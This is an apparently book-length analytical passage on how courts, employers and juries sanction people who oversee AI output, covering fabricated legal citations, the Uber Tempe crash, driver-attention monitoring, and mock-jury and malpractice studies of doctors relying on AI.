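The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, summarised in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps this database of court decisions about content that an AI made up. Two New York lawyers with an injury claim against the airline Avianca did their research with ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and ordered them to write to each judge they had falsely named as the author of an opinion.

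Later penalties were much harsher. The examples below come from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 American cases that a legal data company chose and checked against the court orders. The list isn't a representative sample.

| Case | Date | What the lawyers filed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier v. Goodyear (Texas) | Nov 2024 | Two invented cases, false quotations from six real ones | $2,000 and a course on AI |
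| Johnson v. Dunn (Alabama) | July 2025 | Five faulty citations | Three lawyers reprimanded, removed from the case and referred to the state bar |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon) | Dec 2025, Mar 2026 | 15 invented cases, false quotations from eight real ones | $110,204, and the client's claims dismissed |
| Whiting v. City of Athens (Sixth Circuit) | Mar 2026 | Over two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact | $15,000 each, plus the opponents' legal fees |
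| Lnu v. Blanche (Ninth Circuit) | June 2026 | Invented cases, misattributed quotations | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
| Withers v. City of Aberdeen (Mississippi) | June 2026 | Invented cases, from both sides | Two lawyers fined and barred for two years, two others removed from the case |

Only $15,500 of the Oregon total was a penalty. The judge charged $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of 8 real cases with false quotations. The other $94,704 went to the opposing side for its legal fees. In the Sixth Circuit case, fees also took the total above $100,000, according to the law firm Dinsmore.

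A suspension by one court can lead to suspensions by others. Mullane's opinion in *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI* (2026) explains that after the Ninth Circuit suspended the two immigration lawyers, the Board of Immigration Appeals gave one of them a matching six-month ban, which covered its own appeals, hearings in immigration court and matters handled by Homeland Security. That could be most of an immigration lawyer's work. Suspension also affects people whom a larger fine might not. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer over four invented cases and other violations, and Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the lawyer already owed more than $647,000 in court judgments.

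Courts often reserve the heaviest penalties for lawyers who lie about the mistake. One of the immigration lawyers told the Ninth Circuit three times that AI "was not used", then said it might have been, and the court tied its discipline to this lack of candour. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. A lawyer who reads these orders may conclude that they should confess quickly, which is easier than reading every case. But confession doesn't remove the penalty. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit credited a court-appointed lawyer's prompt and candid answer, but still took him off the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

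### The usual penalty

Most people in Charlotin's database were treated far more leniently than the lawyers in Oregon. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted the American entries on 27 July 2026. The figures include people who represented themselves, about 60% of the cases in both years.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 524 | 668 |
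| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| – under $100 | 10 | 2 |
| – $1,000 to $5,000 | 37 | 26 |
| – over $50,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Referrals to disciplinary authorities | 59 | 21 |

Sanctions between $1,000 and $5,000 were the most common, though they made up only 41% of monetary sanctions over the two years. The share of cases leading to a monetary sanction fell from 19% to 9%, and the share leading to a referral fell from 11% to 3%. Some of this fall may disappear, because courts sometimes set the amount later. The Oregon judge, for example, set the fees three months after ruling against the lawyers. The largest penalties have grown, but there is no sign in these figures that the average case has become more likely to end in a penalty.

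Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Courts ordered a payment in 158 of them, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. More than half of the entries record neither. Many of these lawyers received a warning or an order to explain themselves. The UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a panel whose majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted a sanction.

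The chair of the American Bar Association's committee on professional regulation told Law360, in *Courts 'Turning Up The Heat' On AI Fake Citation Sanctions*, that a referral is only a first step towards a possible ethics case. But if public discipline follows, it is a reputational sanction as well as a professional one, because most states never erase it from a lawyer's record.

A court order doesn't guarantee payment. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that when the opponents who had uncovered a lawyer's false citations tried to collect from him, he gave them the "runaround", and a New York judge had to order him to pay them.

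### Whether the sanctions have failed

By Vaquill's count, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. Langham, counting earlier from the same database, found 208 for 2025 and 256 for 2026 by late July. Many people have concluded from such numbers that sanctions don't work. NPR's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) says that a much-publicised fine had little effect as a warning. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, treat the growing number of filings as evidence against the prediction that sanctions would make lawyers more careful. Judges have said similar things. The Sixth Circuit, for example, wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate".

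The number of cases per quarter has recently begun to fall. Charlotin had logged 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Of these, 462 dated from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far. Part of the decline is probably due to delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases in about six weeks, from 2,184 on 10 October, but at most 117 of those additions date from the fourth quarter. Charlotin must therefore have added at least 33 older decisions, and the totals for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

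We can't learn much about deterrence from either the rise or the fall. The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings lawyers write with AI, how often they skip the checking, how often the AI invents something, and how often a court notices and writes about it. Sanctions are meant to change how often lawyers skip the checking, but in the hypothetical figures below, the other three factors change too.

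| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Share filed unchecked | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Unchecked filings with an invented case | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Share of those that reach a court decision | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Recorded cases | 20 | 300 | 135 |

Recorded cases multiply by 15 between the first and second years, about as much as the real count for American lawyers did from 2024 to 2025, even though lawyers have become twice as careful. In the third year, cases fall by more than half because the AI has improved, although lawyers have become more careless. Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the recent decline in real cases.

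The AI's error rate has certainly changed enough to affect the number of false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The early ones invented or misidentified about 25% of the cases they cited. The best release of mid-2024 did so for 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, did so for 6.57%. If every lawyer had used these free models and checked as much as before, that increase alone could have multiplied the number of false citations by about five. Newer models also cited more cases per document. Lawyers use many other tools, so the real effect was presumably smaller, and the tests don't cover the models of 2026.

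Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* puts the American cases of AI hallucination known at the time at about one in 41,000 of the roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023. But most of those 40 million cases probably involved no AI, and the count includes only errors that somebody caught. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 18% of its entries to lawyers and 64% to people representing themselves. Lee warns that this doesn't show which group makes more mistakes, since nobody knows how many filings each group produces with AI.

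There is also no comparison group. Perhaps cases would have risen twice as fast if judges had done nothing. Researchers could draw random samples of filings from many courts, look up every citation whether or not anyone had complained, and test whether invented cases became rarer after a court imposed a widely reported sanction, compared with courts that had not. Large-scale citation checks are possible. In scientific publishing, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that scientists had cited 146,932 non-existent works in 2025. *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) describes a proposal for American courts to report every AI-related sanction centrally, which would produce a better count of sanctions but still no rate.

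Even a random sample of filings would miss lawyers who file AI citations unread and happen to be right. Researchers could estimate their number by comparing filings with raw AI drafts. If the tools that lawyers use invent 4% of citations, and 1% of the citations in AI-assisted filings are invented, lawyers are removing about three in four of the invented ones. If the tools improve to 2% and courts still see 1% in filings, lawyers are removing only half.

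Evidence on repeat offending is even thinner. At least one lawyer has been sanctioned twice, although Peter Joy, a law professor, told Law360 he is sure that sanctioned lawyers and their firms will never make the same mistake again. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado judge fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in 2025 for a filing with nearly thirty defective citations, then $5,000 in 2026 for describing a trial court's decision as an appeal court's. The second mistake was much smaller, and the lawyer blamed human error. NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes an appeal in which a lawyer submitted more than half of the invented cases after learning that the earlier ones were under suspicion. Two examples can't establish a rate, and nobody seems to have tracked what sanctioned lawyers file afterwards. A fair test would compare them with lawyers whose invented citations went unnoticed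 at the time, because lawyers who file such citations are probably more careless than average.

### Invented cases and subtler errors

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in one public tracker, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. The true share is probably higher, because these errors are harder to notice than invented cases, which appear in no legal database.

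Lawyers who fear only the embarrassment of citing a non-existent case could confirm that every cited case exists without reading any of them. That check would have missed most of the problems in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal in which 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were false but most of the cases were real. When the Ninth Circuit suspended the immigration lawyers, it wrote in a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe that a competent lawyer can't just confirm that a citation is real and roughly on topic, but "must also read and reason".

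Sanctions don't always make lawyers read the cases they cite, even after they learn of an error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

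Software can now find many of these errors, though with many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs written before chatbots became common, then asked AI models with access to legal databases to find them. All but one of the models whose results they broke down by error type found more than 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misstated rulings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Weaker models found only about half of the misquotations and misstatements.

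However, about 59% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged were correct. Claude Code with the Opus 4.8 model raised fewer false alarms, at 24% of its flags, but found only 63% of the errors, compared with 84% for GPT-5. False alarms would make up a larger share of flags in real filings, where errors are less common than in the test. Software can also accept wrong answers. When Demir removed the correct answer from a multiple-choice test of what a cited case decided, six general-purpose language models picked a wrong answer between 38% and 86% of the time, although "none of these" was an option.

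Better detection could raise the expected penalty for an unchecked filing about as much as far larger fines would. In Year 2 of the invented example, 5% of unchecked filings contain an invented case, and 3% of those lead to a decision. If 27% of decisions end in a $3,000 payment, as in Vaquill's count, the expected payment is about $1.20 per unchecked filing. Raising the payment to $110,000 would increase this to about $45. Catching every invented case would increase it to about $40 at the same fine, if judges kept penalizing the same share of a much larger number of cases.

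In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues suggest that courts could use software to screen documents when people file them. This would spare judges a lot of work and help people without lawyers, who often can't afford commercial legal databases. But if the court simply returned a faulty document for correction, lawyers would have less reason to check their own filings. They could rely on the court's software to catch invented cases, and any misstatement it missed would go through.

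### Opponents as checkers

Most courts still rely on people to find the errors. Judges have little time to look for them, and one Texas judge, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), complained of "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations". Opposing lawyers have to answer the brief anyway, and they gain an advantage if they can discredit it.

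Opposing lawyers don't always check each other's citations, though. In the Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides cited cases that didn't exist. In a California dispute over a pet dog, one lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer answered without noticing, then put the same cases into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. That lawyer's client appealed on the ground that the judge had relied on fake law. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that he had lost the right to complain because his lawyer had submitted the order without verifying the citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports several rulings, including this one, in which courts expected lawyers to check their opponents' citations.

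In *Noland*, the court fined the offending lawyer $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which apparently learned of the false quotations only from the court. A Minnesota judge called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's citations, but imposed no sanction. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. Refusing them fees is milder, but clients may bear the loss, as the dog owner did, when their lawyers fail to check an opponent's citations.

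Lawyers who check their opponents' citations can recover their costs. An Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Such awards address a weakness that Tsebelis found in the inspection game, where a bigger penalty only leads the auditor to inspect less. A fee award goes to whoever did the checking and rises with their bill, so it rewards inspection directly. Without it, a client may see no point in paying a lawyer to look for errors in the other side's brief.

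Fee awards still don't reward all checking. An award usually repays the hours spent exposing and contesting a fake, but a lawyer who checks forty citations and finds them all correct recovers nothing. Opponents also collect only if the offender can and will pay, so they have less reason to look when the other side has no money. This situation is common, since people without lawyers appear in 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. An opponent who finds a subtle misstatement also has to persuade the judge of it, which takes longer than showing that a case doesn't exist.

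### The crash in Tempe

Courts usually sanction lawyers for filings they signed themselves, whereas the overseer of a self-driving car may be prosecuted for failing to watch a machine that somebody else built. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake.

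The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated, concluded in 2019 that the crash probably happened because Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road. The phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software failed to predict her path. An attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

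Uber had a camera pointed at its operators and could have reviewed the recordings for phone use, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. The company had also recently reduced the crew from two people to one, so there was no colleague in the car to notice. Operators could look away on trip after trip without consequence, as long as the car drove well. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision and its failure to guard against complacency among the causes.

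In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez, the safety driver, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash and stopped testing for about nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car and added a system that monitored the operator's attention in real time.

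Vasquez had risked a severe penalty all along, but she was unlikely to be caught unless somebody got hurt. One prosecution can't show whether other safety drivers became more careful. Her case took more than five years to resolve, so an operator tempted to look at a phone in 2018 had little reason to expect such a prosecution. Crime research suggests that regularly reviewing the recordings was more likely to change behaviour than the threat of prison.

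### Cameras that watch the driver

Many cars now monitor the driver continuously and sound an alert when attention seems to lapse. This makes detection nearly certain, immediate and cheap, though the usual penalty is only a noise. Such alerts can keep people's eyes on the road without making them ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track, with reminders whenever their attention drifted. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its path, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it, although the researchers had told participants about the car's limits. Many had trusted the car to deal with it.

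Software that tracked a referee's eyes would have the same limit, since it couldn't confirm that the referee had compared the draft with the file.

Drivers can also learn what a monitoring system requires. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. The car checked for force on the steering wheel, and drivers typically responded to a reminder by nudging the wheel within about three seconds. With practice they let far fewer reminders escalate into stronger warnings, but the researchers concluded that they had adapted to make room for distractions. A camera is harder to get around than a wheel sensor because it can detect a driver looking down at a phone, but it can't detect whether a driver facing the road is paying attention to it.

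Alerts seem to work better when an employer follows them up. Fitzharris, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a camera system that detected when commercial drivers' eyes closed from fatigue. Compared with a period of silent recording, these events fell by about two-thirds when the system alerted the driver, and by about 95% when the company was also notified and contacted the driver. The researchers did not assign these conditions at random, and cameras recognise drowsiness more easily than inattention. In an American trial published the same year, Bell and colleagues found that warning lights in the cab had no clear effect on risky driving alone, but reduced it substantially when a supervisor also reviewed the video with the driver and coached them. Uber already had video of its safety drivers in 2018, but supervisors seldom watched it.

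## Mock-jury experiments and malpractice studies

Uber's safety driver faced prosecution after she relied on a car that failed. Professionals can also get into trouble for relying on a machine too little, for example when a doctor overrules an AI's correct advice and the patient dies. Courts have decided too few such cases to show which mistake is riskier for the professional, so researchers describe invented cases to members of the public and ask them to judge as jurors would. An overseer who cared only about avoiding blame, and could predict those judgments, would use them to decide when to follow the AI.

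### Doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356, after excluding the others mainly for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies less risk of liability.

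*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2023 and 2024. The repeat added German adults and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
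|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Number of people | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

The doctor who rejected the standard dose both overruled the AI and departed from normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it. The gap of 1.22 points was the same among doctors who gave the larger dose. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whatever the AI had advised, so agreeing with the AI protected a doctor nearly twice as much as following normal practice did.

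Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the American pattern held up, and the four cases ranked in the same order. But the AI's agreement now made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. The published wording of the question differs slightly between the two papers, so Americans' views of AI may have changed less than this drop suggests.

These ratings help fill in the table of blame for the Nevada referee, in which approval became the safe choice once wrongful rejections brought enough blame. Suppose blame is proportional to how far a rating falls below 7. In 2020, the rating for accepting standard advice that turned out badly was 1.23 points below 7, and the rating for rejecting standard advice was 3.13 below, or 2.5 times as far. A doctor who cared only about blame would then accept standard advice unless at least 72% sure that it was wrong. With the 2023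 ratings, the threshold is 59%. For nonstandard advice the thresholds are 56% and 52%, so the doctor could more or less follow their own judgement. A reasonableness rating is a crude measure of legal risk, but rejecting advice drew more blame than accepting it in both American samples.

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a randomised study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had also missed it or had found it, and some of them also learned how often the AI was wrong.

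In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. A correct flag therefore made the radiologist's position much worse, while a miss by the AI protected the radiologist only slightly, less than a recommendation to release may have protected Kentucky's judges.

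Participants sided with the radiologist more often when they were told the AI's error rates. One of these was the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain an abnormality. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, learning this rate reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Participants may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if a usually reliable AI overlooked it. Participants who knew the error rates also judged radiologists less harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Bernstein suspects that people who aren't told the error rates assume AI "gets everything perfect".

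Radiologists who learned of these results would have good reason never to dismiss a flag. They would also have some reason to keep looking for what the AI had missed, since half the participants still blamed the radiologist for missing it too. But neither case involved a patient who had needless surgery because a radiologist believed a false flag, so the study can't show how much blame that mistake would bring.

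Even without AI, jurors find it hard to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to them, as the radiologist Leonard Berlin wrote in a passage quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. An AI flag points out the abnormality to the radiologist before they decide. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals also store the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a patient's lawyer can easily find out that the radiologist overruled a correct finding.

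The radiologist's workflow also affects the verdict. In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result displayed, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI.

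The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so participants gave the radiologist credit for the process. They may have valued the independent opinion or just the second look, since the versions differed in both. A hospital could respond by requiring two readings of every scan. Unless it also allowed more time, radiologists might record a hasty first opinion, which would help in court but not help the patient.

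### Blame for people with little control

Observers may judge a machine's operator more harshly than the facts justify. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli dairy where an alert signals that a milk tank is empty and needs washing. About one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators who guess from memory whether a tank is empty are right only 90% of the time, so even when they suspect a false alert, the tank is empty in 99.8% of cases.

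Climbing up to look costs the dairy 750 shekels in delay, and washing a full tank costs about 5,040. Obeying a suspicious alert costs an average of 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11 shekels, so the operator should obey every time. Yet when the researchers described an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief all held the operator fully responsible. The supervisor said the operator could have called to ask, but at the same rate a one-minute call would cost 50 shekels in delay, more than it saves on average. Only five people answered, and the one who held the operator mostly blameless was a control-room operator.

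A laboratory experiment gives weaker support. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), 30 students sorted items as defective or intact with the help of an automated alert, and 30 others each watched one of them. Each pair tried a poor alert and a good one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students doing the task rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor alert and 2.5 with the good one. The observers' ratings of the students' contribution fell less, from 4.2 to 3.1.

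Douer and Meyer conclude that observers made too little allowance for the better alert system, but the observers may have noticed that the students contributed more than they should have. By the researchers' measure, the best strategy with that system would have left 12% of the decision to the person, and the students' actual share was 49%.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drives itself for a long time, suddenly requires the driver to take over, and crashes. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they still rated the driver about 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer on a 100-point scale. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to read the news.

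People make allowances when the job leaves less room for judgement. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults judged a reviewer who had approved a flawed legal decision. They rated the reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only organised documents, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for procedural errors. The scenarios changed several things at once, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Still, a juror might more readily excuse a Nevada referee who had no authority to reject a draft than one who lost concentration after reading two hundred drafts.

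In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a confusing emergency. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

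*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how people reassign blame when the law doesn't allow them to blame an AI. The researchers asked 199 people to divide fault for harm involving generative AI, and 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and asked for a new division. One participant had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to its user and 15% to the AI. After the explanation, the participant lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

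How common such shifts are depends on the benchmark. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its blame went to parties other than the company, which is a shift if the company ought to inherit all of it. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the victim or the user received too much in only 27%. The users in these cases had prompted an AI rather than reviewed its work. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham also found no general tendency to spare machines. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether human or machine.

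Defenders of individual responsibility can answer Elish on two grounds. First, most operators have some control, and they need a reason to use it. Elaine Herzberg might have lived if Uber's safety driver had watched the road, even though Uber had made it easy not to. Second, finding an operator at fault can help an injured person get compensation from the company, because the person often has to show that somebody was careless before an employer will pay. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under American law an employer generally takes on all of an employee's share of the liability.

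The need to compensate victims justifies damages that the employer pays. It does not justify prison, dismissal or the loss of a licence, which the operator bears personally and which compensate nobody. The aim of making operators more careful could justify those penalties, but only for lapses that the operator was able to avoid.

### From mock verdicts to malpractice claims

Real juries are more lenient toward doctors than the participants in these surveys are. In 2009, the law professor Philip Peters reviewed two decades of research on malpractice trials and found that doctors won 80% to 90% of jury trials when the evidence of negligence was weak, and about half even when it was strong. Mock jurors usually read a short description of a case in which the harm and its cause are already settled. They hear no expert witness for the defence and don't discuss the case with anyone. Most real claims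 never reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict influences what the two sides will settle for.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. If 2% filed and every claim ended as Bernstein's participants would have decided it, a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed would have a 1% chance of losing a claim, and one who dismissed a correct flag would have a 1.5% chance. The 25-point difference among mock jurors would shrink to half a point. Patients with severe brain damage probably sue more often than average, but the difference would still be far smaller than in the experiment.

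Doctors still worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists said fear of a lawsuit caused them stress. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected a psychiatrist who trusted an AI to be blamed if the patient died: "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." None of the mock-jury experiments tested whether expecting lawsuits or blame makes doctors examine AI output more carefully.

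### Whether malpractice liability improves care

Research on ordinary malpractice, nearly all of it from before doctors used AI, shows how professionals respond to the threat of being sued. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), published in the medical journal JAMA, reviewed 37 studies published since 1990. The studies measured liability pressure by factors such as insurance premiums, the number and size of payments, and state laws that limit damages. They compared these with deaths, birth injuries, hospital readmissions and other signs of poor care.

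| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some or limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The review concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Most of the studies compare somewhat more liability with somewhat less, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if patients could not sue at all.

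Active-duty members of the American military can't sue over treatment in a military hospital, but their families can. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used this difference, together with closures of base hospitals that forced patients to get care elsewhere. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

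A later study, Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), points the other way. It followed five states that limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Preventable complications in their hospitals gradually became more common relative to states without new limits. This is good evidence that liability can deter some carelessness, perhaps because hospitals spend less on safety when claims become cheaper, but it doesn't show that individual doctors changed how closely they examined scans.

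Insurance is one reason to expect malpractice liability to have a weak effect on individual doctors. Insurers pay almost all malpractice damages, and they usually set a doctor's premium by specialty and location, with little regard to the doctor's record. A careless radiologist and a careful one in the same city may pay similar premiums. A lawsuit still takes up the doctor's time, causes distress and does some damage to their reputation, and no policy covers these harms.

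Claims are also rare and poorly matched to mistakes. Jena and colleagues reported in 2011 that about 7% of American doctors faced a claim each year and fewer than 2% had one that led to a payment. Doctors who reviewed 1,452 closed claims for Studdert and colleagues (2006) judged that 37% involved no error. Roughly a quarter of the claims without an error led to a payment, while roughly a quarter of those with an injury caused by error did not. The average claim took five years to resolve, and a doctor who reads scans will have read tens of thousands more by the time they learn that one reading was below standard.

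Even immediate evidence doesn't always correct a doctor's reliance on AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially responsive to a treatment. Doctors saw the patients' recoveries, which showed the classification made no difference, but most continued to believe it. They gave the treatment more often to patients the AI had classified as especially responsive, even when it worked for nobody.

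The standard of care the law sets for doctors may matter more than the damages it makes them pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied states that changed the standard by which courts judged doctors. Care seemed to improve where the new standard required more than local doctors had been doing, while limits on damages made no detectable difference. A specific duty, such as reading a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, might therefore change practice more than higher damages for carelessness.

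Liability pressure can also lead doctors to practise *defensive medicine*, protecting themselves in ways that don't help the patient. Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania specialists during an insurance crisis and reported in 2005 that 93% practised it. Many ordered unnecessary scans or referred patients to other doctors, and some avoided risky procedures and patients. The doctors were describing their own behaviour when they had a political interest in lower liability, so the 5% saving in military hospitals is a better guide to the scale of defensive medicine.

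An AI that flags many scans gives doctors more occasions to practice defensive medicine. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false can dismiss it and risk the harsher verdict that Bernstein's participants gave, or order another scan at the patient's expense. Ordering another scan looks like diligent oversight in the records, even if the radiologist never examined the first image.

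## Designing liability, audits and sanctions for AI oversight

A regulator reading those records would see a qualified radiologist responding to every flag. The EU's AI Act would give the regulator little reason to look further, because it covers how organisations arrange human oversight and contains little about how well people do it.

### What the law requires and whom it can punish

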